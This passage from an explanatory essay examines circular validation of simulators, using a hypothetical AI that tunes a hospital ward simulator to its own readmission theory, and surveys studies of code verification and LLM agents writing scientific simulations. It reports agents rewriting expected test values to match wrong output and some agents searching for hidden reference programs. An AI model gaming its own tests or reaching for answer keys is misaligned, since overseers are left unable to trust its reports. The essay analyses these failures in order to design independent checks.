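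In neuroscience, circularity usually arises when researchers use the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A simulation on a page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the effect. The simulated brain region responded equally to two conditions, A and B. The researchers drew the region's boundary by looking for places that responded more to A than to another condition, D, and then compared A with B in the same data. They found a significant but false difference (*p* < 0.01). When they drew the boundary with independent data, the distortion disappeared.

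The science journalist Sharon Begley writes in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team found double dipping in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five top journals published in a year.

The ward AI may have done the same thing. It found the 90% line by searching the hospital's records, then used those records to set the simulator's numbers. Suppose crowding has no effect, and the AI tried 20 unrelated ways of grouping patients, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one would. A simulator fitted to the same records would then reproduce that chance pattern, and every policy based on the pattern would seem to work.

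Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, broadens the idea of circular analysis to include any analysis that gives a model a test it would almost always pass, and then accepts the model because it passed. Rubinov estimates that circular explanations of things already known have affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. These studies compared a new idea with a weak alternative that left out known facts, so the new idea got credit for explaining those facts. The remedy is to compare the new idea with a benchmark model that includes all the important known facts.

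The removal test described so far uses a weak alternative, a program in which every patient has the same chance of readmission. Wards fill up in winter, when patients may also be older and sicker, and doctors already knew that sicker patients come back more often. A better comparison would first let readmission depend on age and illness, then test whether a full ward makes any further difference.

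### Reading the gauge again

Philosophers call this problem "bootstrapping" or "easy knowledge". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's petrol gauge works. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is clearly flawed, because she had no evidence about the tank except the gauge's own readings.

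Stewart Cohen noticed that the problem arises for any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know it is reliable. Requiring them to establish reliability first threatens to rule out knowledge altogether. William Alston argued that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without at some point relying on them. Philosophers still disagree about what goes wrong. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, traces part of the error to a misused assumption about perfect memory.

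The hospital doesn't have to settle this, because it has sources other than the AI, much as Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank. People can demand an outside check on one AI's simulator without having to doubt their own eyesight.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* gives the diagnosis that best fits the ward case. A king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, so he orders the jester to tell true tales of his conquests if he has had any, and to make up convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester is a ladies' man and tells only true tales, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard such tales in either case.

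Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. An investigation is no-lose if, beforehand, the investigator has no justification for a claim, knows that the investigation will not justify rejecting it, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true. Titelbaum writes that "if an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either," and argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow no-lose investigations, with a few exceptions for cases like memory loss.

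Bayes' rule gives the same result. A person's belief before a test has to equal the average of the possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so a test can raise the belief only if some outcome would lower it. With the AI's simulator, a pass has a probability of 0.83 and would raise the managers' belief to 0.229, while a failure has a probability of 0.17 and would lower it to 0.059. The weighted average, 0.83 × 0.229 + 0.17 × 0.059, is 0.20, which was their belief before the test.

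By this standard, the first run of the ward program was a weak but real test, because the holding rule could lose and did. But the whole process of revising until the rule won was a no-lose investigation. Managers who understood the arrangement could have predicted the win before the AI wrote any code.

### Don't scientists simulate their own theories?

Astronomers constantly test their ideas in simulations they built themselves, and few people would call astronomy circular. If this is acceptable for people, it may seem unfair to object when an AI does it.

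Letting the developer of a method shape its test causes trouble among people too. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how statisticians who propose a new method are expected to show that it beats the old ones, and may simulate the kind of data on which it does well. The paper proposes neutral benchmarks that accumulate over time. Pawel and colleagues likewise recommend that journals and funders encourage neutral comparisons, and that researchers register their plans in advance. Both proposals concern human researchers, so the hospital is applying an existing standard to the AI rather than a harsher one.

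But the main difference is that an astronomer checks the simulation's predictions against observations of the sky. The theory can fail that check even if the astronomer wrote the program to favor it. The ward managers have only run the simulation. If they count the simulated readmissions as results, they are treating a prediction as an observation.

### Don't all simulations just unfold their assumptions?

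A more philosophical objection is that no simulation can produce more than its makers put in, so the ward program is no worse than any other. Beisbart and Norton (2012) defend the premise of this objection in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*. They distinguish discovery, which requires contact with the thing being studied, from inference, which transforms knowledge that people already have. Cavendish made a discovery when he measured the gravitational pull between lead masses. Running a simulation is inference because the result follows from the equations and starting conditions, and a patient person could in principle check each step.

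They argue that this is also true of Monte Carlo simulations, which can look like experiments because they use random numbers. One of their examples estimates π/4 (about 0.7854) by averaging a formula over random numbers. One run with 100 numbers gave 0.816, and a run with 10,000 gave 0.785. The answer was fixed from the start, and using more random numbers only brought the estimate closer to it.

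The ward program draws random numbers to decide which patients return, so its weekly saving varies. Over 1,000 simulated weeks, the average saving is 20, with a 95% margin of about 0.3 either way. That margin measures only how precisely the simulation estimates the saving implied by the 30% and 10% written into its code, but a manager who sees "20 ± 0.3" on a slide may well take it for a precise finding about patients.

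*Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations follow the logic of arguments but argues that people use them and learn from them differently. It calls them surrogate experiments, which people knowingly perform on the wrong kind of thing. Whether simulations are inferences or surrogate experiments matters little for the hospital, because either way running the program involves no new contact with patients.

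Beisbart and Norton seem to be right about where a simulation's power comes from, but simulations, like other arguments, differ in how well people can support their premises without assuming the conclusion. In a pendulum simulation, the premises are a law of motion, the strength of gravity and the length of the pendulum. People can check all of these without first agreeing where the pendulum will swing. In the ward program, the disputed claim is itself a premise. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) separates four questions that are easy to confuse: whether the deduction is logically correct, whether the numbers are right, whether the model fits the facts, and whether it applies to the situation at hand. The ward program's logic and arithmetic could be flawless even if nobody knows whether its model fits any patient.

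### What the ward simulator is still good for

A circular simulation can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent. If the holding rule loses even in a simulated ward where rushed discharge is real, then the AI's advice doesn't follow from its own theory, and the managers can reject the advice without deciding whether the theory is true.

It can also reveal consequences that nobody had noticed. Beisbart and Norton point out that inference produces new knowledge whenever people did not already know the result. In the ward case, holding 100 patients for an average of one extra day uses 100 bed-days a week, or about 14 beds. If a readmitted patient stays for five days, preventing 20 readmissions frees the same 100 bed-days. So even if everything the AI teaches is true, the rule frees more bed-days than it uses only when the average hold is shorter than a day. If the average hold is longer,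 the ward gets fuller, which pushes more discharges over the 90% line. If the extra risk were 10 percentage points instead of 20, the limit would be half a day. This may be why the rule lost in the early versions, before the AI raised the extra risk.

These results are conditional, and the managers can use them that way. Someone who thinks the AI is probably wrong about rushed discharge can still accept that a two-day hold would be a bad idea.

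Perhaps the best use of a circular simulation is to find out which measurement would decide the matter. Wirgin defends the inverse crime on these grounds, with the example of locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. If the true position is φ and the wave has wavenumber *k* (which rises with its frequency), then the same reflection fits every position

ε = φ + *n*π/*k*, where *n* is any whole number

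Using the same model in both directions still reveals many wrong answers that fit as well as the right one. It also shows that changing the frequency can rule them out, because only the wrong positions shift. If the mirror is at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, one frequency might allow 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Another might allow 0.05, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80, which leaves 0.30 as the only position that fits both.

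The managers can use the ward program in the same way, by comparing it with a second version. This version replaces the hidden state with the assumption that patients who leave full wards come back more often only because they were sicker to begin with. It would also send 30% of them back, so a match with the readmission records can't show which explanation is right. But the two versions give different results when the staff hold a patient. The patient's risk falls to 10% if rushed discharge is real, but stays at 30% if the patient was simply sicker.

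The hospital therefore needs to compare the readmission rate of held patients with that of similar patients whom the staff sent home as usual. Based on the program's own figures, it would need about 62 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. That many patients would pass through its full wards in little more than a week.

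## Checking that the code computes the intended model

The ward program's conditional results, such as the advice to keep the average hold under a day, are useful only if the program correctly computes what follows from its assumptions. Checking this is called verification, and an engineer can do it without patient data. Comparing the program with real outcomes is a separate task.

### Problems with known answers

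The simplest test is to give the program a problem whose answer people already know. In a steady ward, the average number of patients equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay. If 300 patients arrive each week and stay 6.5 days on average, the simulated ward should hold about 279. If it settles at 250, the program has a bug.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira checked their factory simulator against 15 values from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Twelve fell within the 95% margins around the simulated averages. Three misses looks high, since only about one in 20 should miss by chance, but all three came from the same sample of simulated arrivals, and each simulated average was within 0.5% of the theoretical value.

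Known answers exist mostly for simple problems, which may not test every part of the program. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* gives the example of a fluid between two plates, one of which slides. The fluid's speed changes evenly from one plate to the other, so the equation's diffusion term is zero. A programmer could multiply that term by the wrong number and still get the right answer.

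### Shrinking the step

Many simulators advance in small steps of time or divide space into a grid, because a computer can't follow continuous change exactly. Each method has an order of accuracy *p*, which describes how fast its error should fall as the step size *h* gets smaller. The error is roughly proportional to *hᵖ*, so halving the step halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. An engineer can work out the order that a program actually achieves from two runs:

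*p* = ln(*E₂*/*E₁*) / ln(*h₂*/*h₁*)

where *E₁* is the error with the smaller step *h₁*, and *E₂* is the error with the larger step *h₂*.

Suppose a ward of 100 patients stops admitting people, and patients leave at a rate of 0.5 a day for each patient still there. If *N* is the number remaining, then d*N*/d*t* = −0.5*N*, and after two days 100*e*⁻¹ ≈ 36.788 patients should be left, since the equation allows fractions of a patient. A second-order program can solve this by estimating how many patients will remain halfway through each step and using that number to calculate how many leave during the step.

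The table compares the correct program with two faulty ones. In one, the programmer used the number of patients at the start of the step instead of halfway through. In the other, the method is right but somebody typed a rate of 0.45 instead of 0.5.

| Step, in days | Error of the correct program | Error with the wrong variable | Error with the wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.275 | 11.788 | 5.625 |
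| 1/2 | 0.465 | 5.147 | 4.236 |
| 1/4 | 0.105 | 2.427 | 3.953 |
| 1/8 | 0.025 | 1.181 | 3.889 |
| Order, from the last two rows | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.02 |

With the smallest step, the program with the wrong variable gives 35.6 patients, which looks reasonable, and its result approaches the right answer as the step shrinks. The bug is detectable because the error only halves each time the step shrinks, when it should fall to a quarter. The error of the program with the wrong rate levels off at about 3.87 instead of approaching zero.

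People make such mistakes too. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira built two of their test models by hand, and in both models one of the researchers entered an average time in a field meant for a rate.

Roy ranks the criteria for checking code by rigour. The weakest is an expert's opinion that the output looks right. The strongest is a match between the observed and expected order of accuracy, because code with a bug is least likely to meet it.

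### Choosing the answer first

The order test needs an exact answer to measure errors against, and complicated equations rarely have one that people can find. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this. An engineer picks the answer first, then works out which problem it solves. For a ward that does admit patients, the steps are:

1. Write down the equation that the program should solve. Here it is d*N*/d*t* = −0.5*N* + *a*(*t*), where *a*(*t*) is the number of admissions per day.
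2. Choose an answer, such as *N*(*t*) = 60 + 20 sin *t*.
3. Derive the admissions that would produce it. Putting the answer into the equation gives *a*(*t*) = 30 + 10 sin *t* + 20 cos *t*.
4. Run the program with those admissions and 60 patients at the start, using several step sizes.
5. Measure how far the output is from 60 + 20 sin *t*.
6. Check that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

The chosen answer doesn't have to match how a real ward would behave. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) explains that the chosen answer doesn't solve the original equation, so engineers add a term to the equation that makes the answer an exact solution. They can also choose an answer that exercises every part of the equation, which avoids the problem with the sliding plates.

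*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) used this method to audit a collection of equation solvers intended for training language models. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the researchers chose a travelling wave, *a* + *b* sin(2π(*x* − *ct*)), as the solution and derived the problem from it. They also checked that errors fell at the expected rate as the grid got finer.

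Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, report that the method can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Their blind tests included other mistakes that it can't expose. Roy says that it generally can't find bugs that only make a program slow or likely to crash, and that it works best when the solution is smooth. The ward program has a sudden jump at 90% occupancy and moves individual patients at random, so queueing formulas and simple head counts are better ways to check it.

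### Totals that have to balance

Under a conservation law, a total can change only by what enters or leaves. Engineers can check this on any run, even if nobody knows the right answer. *FEM-Bench* (2025), a set of coding problems in structural mechanics, lists related checks that are standard in that field, including whether forces balance, whether energy is consistent and whether symmetric problems have symmetric solutions.

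A simulation can pass a mass check and still model the wrong scenario. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) had AI agents set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. One request was to inject 2 kg of gas per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The agents wrote input files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection. The mass check still passed because the amount of gas in the rock matched the amount injected.

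In another test, Taverniers and colleagues deliberately gave the sealing layer above the gas the same permeability as the storage rock. That simulation also ran to the end and passed the physics checks, so they now compare the input file with the request too. They also have ordinary code, not the language model, write the injection schedule. All five complete runs with these changes followed the request.

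### Agents that passed their own tests

AI agents can run all these checks themselves, but they often choose checks that miss the errors in their code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this with finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small pieces to compute how it bends, stretches or vibrates. They gave 15 language models 17 tasks, with five attempts at each.

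Each model first wrote programs without being able to run them. In a separate exercise, it wrote tests, which counted as successful if they accepted a correct program and rejected known faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of successful tests, 82.6%. Only 54.1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs were correct, yet it ranked third in testing. A model that writes good simulators may therefore still write poor tests for them.

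Six of the models then worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it. They used either SimpleAgent, a minimal setup that the researchers built, or OpenHands, a general coding tool. Out of 1,020 runs, 926 ended with a program that the researchers could evaluate, and 249 of those programs (about 27%) were wrong. The agent had done some checking in all 249 of those runs.

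Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures into six overlapping categories:

| Problem with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape |
| Agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | It took the symmetry of a matrix as a sign that the whole formulation was right |
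| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% | It misread a material parameter, then used the same misreading to work out the expected results |
| Agent adjusted the test to fit the code | 12.0% | It replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing | 6.0% | An untested edit produced a negative value for accumulated permanent strain |
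| Tests were too lenient | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

More thorough testing would probably have caught many of the errors in the first two rows. Shared errors are harder to fix, because an agent that has misunderstood the problem can keep writing tests based on the same misunderstanding. This is the main risk when an AI teacher writes the tests for its own simulator.

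The percentages cover only failed runs. Agents whose programs were correct may have used equally narrow tests, so the percentages don't show how much a particular weakness raises the risk of failure. The classification also relies on language models. Three judged each run and agreed completely on 104 of the 249, and a fourth decided the rest.

### Giving the tests to another agent

The researchers then tried separating the two jobs. A coder agent wrote the program, and a tester agent wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the program but couldn't read its source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next. Only the tester could approve a submission.

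In one exchange, Fable wrote a program for a problem about stretching a rubber-like material, and its first version matched an exact solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra, as tester, tried other shapes and loads and found failures. One test moved the object's whole boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the researchers' evaluation.

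Hamdi and colleagues measured reliability as the chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed. A task with three successes in five attempts scores only 10%, because just one of the ten possible groups of three attempts contains no failure. The average across tasks was 88.8% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. Claude Opus 5, the best single agent in SimpleAgent, scored 77.1% there and 78.8% in OpenHands.

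The pairs used different models from the single agents, so this result is weaker evidence for separate testers than it looks. Neither Fable nor Astra worked as a single agent in this study. When they had no tools and wrote programs without running them, Fable scored 79.4%, slightly better than the best single agent, and Astra scored 68.8%. Fable's improvement to 88.8% as part of a pair could come from running the code, having a second model, separating the roles, or some mixture of these. To find out, researchers would have to run Fable and Astra as single agents with the same computing budget. Hamdi and colleagues recommend a comparison of this sort.

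The testers also approved some faulty programs. Of 85 submissions from each pair, six failed the independent evaluation when Fable was the tester, and ten when Astra was.

### Checks that don't depend on the coder

Another approach is to automate the mathematical checks a specialist would do. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, built a system with three parts. A language model turns a plain-language request into a specification that lists the equations, starting conditions and required accuracy. Before anything runs, the Judge Agent checks the specification and the proposed method, including whether the units are consistent, whether the problem has a single stable solution and whether the method will converge. Another agent then writes and runs the solver, and the Judge Agent checks the results for conservation, symmetry and physically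 impossible values.

Yang counted silent failures, meaning wrong answers given without a warning. Without the Judge Agent, 56 of 134 cases (42%) failed silently. The checks before the run reduced this to eight (6%), and the checks afterwards to two (1.5%). Both remaining failures occurred where a tiny change can tip a system from one behaviour to another, as in a column about to buckle.

Yang had used 12 of the 134 cases to design the checks and made another 50 deliberately difficult, so 42% isn't the failure rate for ordinary work. The other 72 are better evidence because they came from 12 outside scientists, an independent coordinator collected them, and Yang fixed the criteria before running them. On these, the system succeeded 89% of the time with the Judge Agent and 53% without it. Yang founded the company that develops the system and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest.

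The weak point is the specification. When Yang gave the language model 20 ambiguous or incomplete requests, it wrote the wrong equations for four. Yang reports in one place that the Judge Agent caught all four, and in another that it caught 75%. Either way, the guarantee of accuracy applies only if the specification is right. Rushed discharge would pass checks of units and stability, because an equation with a hidden state can satisfy both.

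*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the specification more directly. It uses MOOSE, an open-source simulator whose input files consist of ready-made blocks. Each block stands for a known term in an equation, so an ordinary program can read the file and reconstruct the equation it encodes. The researchers built MooseBench, a set of 220 requests with expert-written input files, and scored each generated file from 0 to 1 by how much of its reconstructed equation and conditions matched the expert's.

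Song and colleagues first let three language models repair their files using only the simulator's error messages. Depending on the model, 39% to 40% of all cases then ran but scored below 0.85. Repairing a file this way can introduce wrong physics. If a block refers to something undefined, a model may delete the block, and if that block described change over time, the program will solve a steady problem instead. When the researchers gave the models a list of mismatches in the equations, the share that ran but scored below 0.85 fell to between 28% and 31%. They counted a file as running even if it only started to solve or went two seconds without an error, so some of these simulations may not have finished.

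Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira found similar failures in factory models. Their agents built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts, and only comparison with reference models revealed all the faulty ones. It made little difference whether a model had to build and run before the agent studied it. One agent produced 24 valid models out of 27 with that requirement and 23 out of 27 without it.

MooseBench has two limits that matter for an AI-taught concept. First, its score mostly measures the structure of the equations. The 12.5% of imperfect files with errors only in coefficients or material properties still scored 0.94 on average. A ward program that uses 30% instead of 10% has this type of error. Second, the expert's version exists only in the benchmark. In ordinary use, the system compares the file with the language model's own interpretation of the request, so if the model misunderstands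 the request, the file can contain the same mistake and still match. Song and colleagues state that a high score doesn't certify that a simulation is physically valid.

### A reference used twice

Most of these studies compare the AI's code with a trusted reference. The comparison is less convincing if the reference also guided the AI's work. Bamber and Wong (2026), in *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*, asked Qwen3.6-27B to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a thin piece of silicon. They used a statistical test to compare the distribution of energy left in the silicon with the distribution from a reference simulation. A run passed if the test found no significant difference at the 1% level.

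Of 50 runs, 21 passed (42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 56%). Only five of the others failed the statistical test. Sixteen ran out of room for text, four ended with unresolved errors, and four finished without a test result. The test was strict enough to reject one simulation whose energy spread differed from the reference by about 2%.

But the model saw the test result during the run and could revise its simulation after a failure, with up to five attempts. Bamber and Wong had also used the same request and reference to develop the model's tools. As they point out, the success rate may therefore be too optimistic for new requests. The 21 passes show that the system can reproduce this reference with help from it, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do on a detector that nobody has simulated yet.

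Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira guarded against this by holding back four tasks while designing the agents' tools. They also fixed the pass criteria before the main runs and used a separate program to judge each model. In early runs of the finite element study, some agents went looking for the reference programs, so the researchers moved OpenHands into an isolated environment. A hospital that writes its own test cases should keep some of them, with their answers, where the AI teacher can't read them. A second simulator could also serve as a reference, though separately written programs can contain the same errors.

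### Counting the ward's patients

In the ward case, the analyst checks that the program neither creates nor loses patients. A lost patient could bias the result because the program can never count that patient as readmitted. If the program lost only patients whom the staff had held, the holding rule would appear to prevent readmissions even if it had no effect.

At the end of each week, the totals should satisfy:

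patients at the end = patients at the start + new patients + readmissions − patients who left

Under current practice, the simulated ward starts a typical week with 280 patients. It takes in 250 new patients and 50 readmissions, and 300 patients leave, so 280 should remain. In the first week of the holding rule, readmissions are still 50 because they come from earlier discharges. But 14 patients are still waiting to go home when the week ends, so only 286 leave and 294 should remain. The program's output matches both totals.

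The total can be right even if the program loses one patient and counts another twice. The analyst therefore numbers every simulated patient and checks every night that each number appears in exactly one place. All the patients are accounted for, with and without the holding rule.

This rules out one way a bug could have favoured the rule, but correct code can still compute a false model, including one that favours the AI's own concept. The AI left transfers between wards out of the data, and the totals still balance because the program has no transfers to count. They would also balance if the readmission rate after a crowded discharge were 10% or 60% instead of 30%. A manufactured solution wouldn't help either, because the engineer would derive the test problem from equations that already contained the 30%.

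## Checking the simulator against the world

The ward program counts its patients correctly, but they may not behave like the hospital's patients. Most people would start with a history check, which tests whether a simulator reproduces recorded outcomes. The analyst runs the program under current practice and gets 50 readmissions a week, 30 of them from full wards, which matches the hospital's records.

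The AI set the readmission rates from those same records, so the match was almost certain. Even a match with fresh records would be weak evidence that the simulator can predict what will happen if the managers hold patients back, which is what they want to know. A simulator can reproduce every week in which nobody held patients back and still get that prediction wrong.

### A perfect score and a wrong answer

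*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with this fault. A language model wrote it from the rules and records of a loan process in which every applicant spent one day filling in a form. The program read each applicant's time from the records but used the one-day figure from the published rules instead. It reproduced every recorded outcome in all four runs, and the platform's check accepted it with a perfect score. But when it was used to simulate an applicant finishing the form in one second, it still allowed a whole day. The error also affected other applicants waiting for the same workers.

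If *d* is the time an applicant takes, the two versions of the program compute:

- correct: finish = start + *d*
- faulty: finish = start + 1 day

These agree whenever *d* is one day, so ten thousand more records like the first ones would not have exposed the fault, but a single record of an applicant who took two days would have.

The hospital's records have the same gap. Staff have never deliberately kept a patient who was ready to leave, so the hold length is zero for every patient. The line that computes a hold's effect on a patient could contain any number, and the program would still pass the history check.

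### How the output should move

A tester who doesn't know the right output can often still work out a rule for how it should change when an input changes. Software testers call this rule a metamorphic relation. Clark, Prifling and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software*, give the example sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). A tester can run a sine program on 1 and on π − 1 and check that the results match, without knowing that both should be about 0.841.

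One of their case studies is Covasim, an epidemic model that informed COVID-19 policy in several countries. It has 64 input parameters, and for most scenarios nobody knows the right output. Covasim's existing tests run 88% of its code, but many have no correct answer to compare with, and the two vaccine tests just plot the results for a person to inspect. A relation would give the tester a definite property to check, such as that a more effective vaccine should not lead to more infections. Covasim uses random numbers, so the tester would have to compare many runs with each vaccine.

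Those runs can take hours, so Clark and colleagues estimate the effect of a change from runs that already exist. If the runs with the better vaccine also had younger populations, a simple comparison would mix the effects of vaccine and age. To avoid this, they draw a causal diagram and adjust for whatever influences both the input and the outcome. A hospital that compares readmissions from full and quiet wards has to adjust for the patients' illnesses in the same way.

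Raunak and Olsen (2021) argue that metamorphic testing suits both verification and validation. Much depends on where the relation comes from. A relation taken from the program's design can only test the code, but one taken from people's experience of real wards also tests the model. A senior nurse could write down a few before hearing about rushed discharge:

- Holding a patient overnight takes up a bed that night.
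- Holding a patient changes nothing that happened earlier.
- Adding beds does not lengthen waits in the emergency department.

The list can't include "Held patients come back less often", because that is the claim the managers want to test. An AI teacher that wrote the list might well include it, and its program would pass. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026), AI agents refine the relations, and another agent checks the resulting tests against a functional specification. That check is a useful safeguard if people wrote the specification, but in the ward case the only specification is the AI's own account of how the ward works.

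### Vouch

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues use metamorphic relations in Vouch, a software library that decides whether to accept a simulator's answer to a particular what-if question. One of their questions asks when a certain case would end if one technician were unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00 on the first day. Vouch works in four steps:

1. **Structured change.** A language model translates the question into a fixed form that specifies the run, the pool of workers, the hours and the outcome to report. Vouch then checks this against the document that describes the process. It rejects the request if, for example, there is no such pool.
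2. **History check.** Vouch runs the simulator on the unchanged inputs of that run, and the results must equal the recorded ones exactly.
3. **Tests aimed at the requested change.** In the technician's case, no task may start on the missing worker during those four hours. If the question concerns one applicant's time, Vouch adds an hour to another applicant's. That applicant's results must change, and nothing earlier may. If Vouch changes an input for a step that never took place, nothing at all may change.
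4. **Record of past failures.** Vouch notes each kind of change that the simulator gets wrong and refuses later answers that depend on it. A pass counts only for the same run, so Vouch repeats the tests on new records or under new rules.

Vouch accepts an answer only if the simulator passes the history check, has no relevant failures, and passes at least one test that exercises the changed input. Vouch never checks the answer itself. The faulty loan program fails at step 3 because its output stays the same when another applicant takes an hour longer.

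The researchers tested Vouch on simulators of loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and IT operations. They computed the right answers with separate reference simulators. The main results cover 7,056 program-question pairs, using 62 programs that two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, wrote on three platforms.

| Platform | Pairs | Wrong answers with no added check | Wrong after history check | Wrong after Vouch | Pairs Vouch trusted |
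|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTF-Tools | 2,736 | 243 | 202 | 0 | 70.5% |
| DEVS-Gen | 2,496 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 78.2% |
| Coding agent | 1,824 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| All three | 7,056 | 277 | 207 | 5 | 80.1% |

The 277 wrong answers were 4.4% of all the answers the programs gave. If Vouch had refused the same number of answers at random, about 246 wrong answers would have remained instead of five, so answering less often explains only a small part of the drop. Vouch also refused 430 of the 6,075 correct answers.

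Of the wrong answers, 195 followed a change in routing probabilities (the shares of cases that take each path), which never varied in the records. In one example, six loan programs all passed the history check and gave an application's recorded finishing time of about 13 hours. The right answer under the new shares was more than 57 hours.

Tests that changed randomly chosen kinds of input barely helped, leaving 205 wrong answers compared with 207 for the history check. Nearly all the improvement came from tests the researchers designed for particular kinds of change. The researchers leave open whether Vouch would do as well on faults that its tests don't target. An AI teacher that introduces a new kind of intervention would need a new test, and somebody other than the AI should write it.

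### Where Vouch adds nothing

On two platforms in the table, Vouch removed no errors beyond those the history check had found. The coding agent's programs made no errors to begin with, and on DEVS-Gen the same number of errors remained after each check. The researchers also tried programs written by weaker, openly available models. Most of these programs failed the history check, so Vouch accepted answers for only 4.2% of the pairs.

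The researchers then changed the rules by adding one worker to a pool, which caused more trouble. Without further checks, the old programs got 47.1% of new questions wrong. Every program failed the history check on records made under the new rules, so Vouch accepted none of their answers. A simpler method did better here. A language model answered each question from the rules and records, without a simulator, and the researchers accepted the program's answer only if the two agreed. They accepted answers to 47.4% of the questions, and none were wrong.

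The study also has a mild form of the problem it addresses. Claude models wrote the programs under test, helped write the reference simulators, and wrote an independent checker for some of those simulators. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would not reveal a misreading shared by all of these. They reduced the risk by working some cases by hand and making fresh attempts to get the answers from the documents alone.

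For a hospital, the bigger limitation is that Vouch needs a document that states how the process works. The loan rules specify what happens when a form takes longer, but no such document specifies how another night in hospital affects a patient in a hidden state.

### When nobody can observe the main outcome

Engineers often have to predict something that nobody has measured yet. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, propose a way to judge such predictions when a model combines a well-established theory with less reliable parts. They write the theory as

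*R*(*u*, *τ*; *r*) = 0

where *u* is the state of the system, *r* is the scenario, and *τ* is a quantity that the theory needs but doesn't supply. An "embedded model" fills the gap:

*τ* ≈ *τₘ*(*u*; *s*, *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for numbers fitted to data, and *s* is the embedded model's own scenario, which may differ from *r*. This difference makes the prediction possible. For example, engineers can predict how an unbuilt bridge will behave because laboratories have tested its steel at the loads it will carry, and the theory of forces, which is not in doubt, connects those tests to the bridge.

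Oliver and colleagues require the embedded model to stay within the range where people have calibrated and tested it. After fitting the model and comparing it with data, they also ask whether those comparisons were demanding enough to support the specific prediction being made.

In the ward program, the head count is the reliable theory and the readmission rate is the embedded model. The managers can rely on the estimate that 100 one-day holds take up about 14 beds, because it needs only the head count. The prediction that the holds prevent 20 readmissions depends on the readmission rate for held patients, and the records include no held patients. By the standard of Oliver and colleagues, that prediction has no support yet.

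Even without observing the hidden state, the hospital can check the program's other components, such as how many patients arrive each hour, how long they stay and how quickly an empty bed fills. Errors in these could mislead the managers about how often the ward goes over 90%, but accurate arrival numbers wouldn't correct a wrong readmission rate.

Side predictions test the concept more directly. In the AI's program, the readmission rate jumps from 10% to 30% as occupancy passes 90%. If full wards just have sicker patients, there is no obvious reason for a jump at that point, since patients who leave at 89% and at 91% should be about equally ill. The analyst can compare these two groups in records that the AI has never seen, because the AI chose the 90% line by searching the old ones. A jump would be good evidence for the concept but weaker evidence for the advice. The harm might come from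 something earlier in a crowded stay, such as a missed physiotherapy session, and another night might not undo it.

The hospital can also try small, low-risk interventions. If rushed discharges come from skipped last checks, having a nurse phone patients the next day to go through those checks should prevent some readmissions. The hospital could decide by coin toss who gets a call. Under the AI's theory, the calls should help patients who left full wards more than the rest. If the calls made no difference, another version of the theory could still be right, but the AI would have to specify what a rushed discharge consists of.

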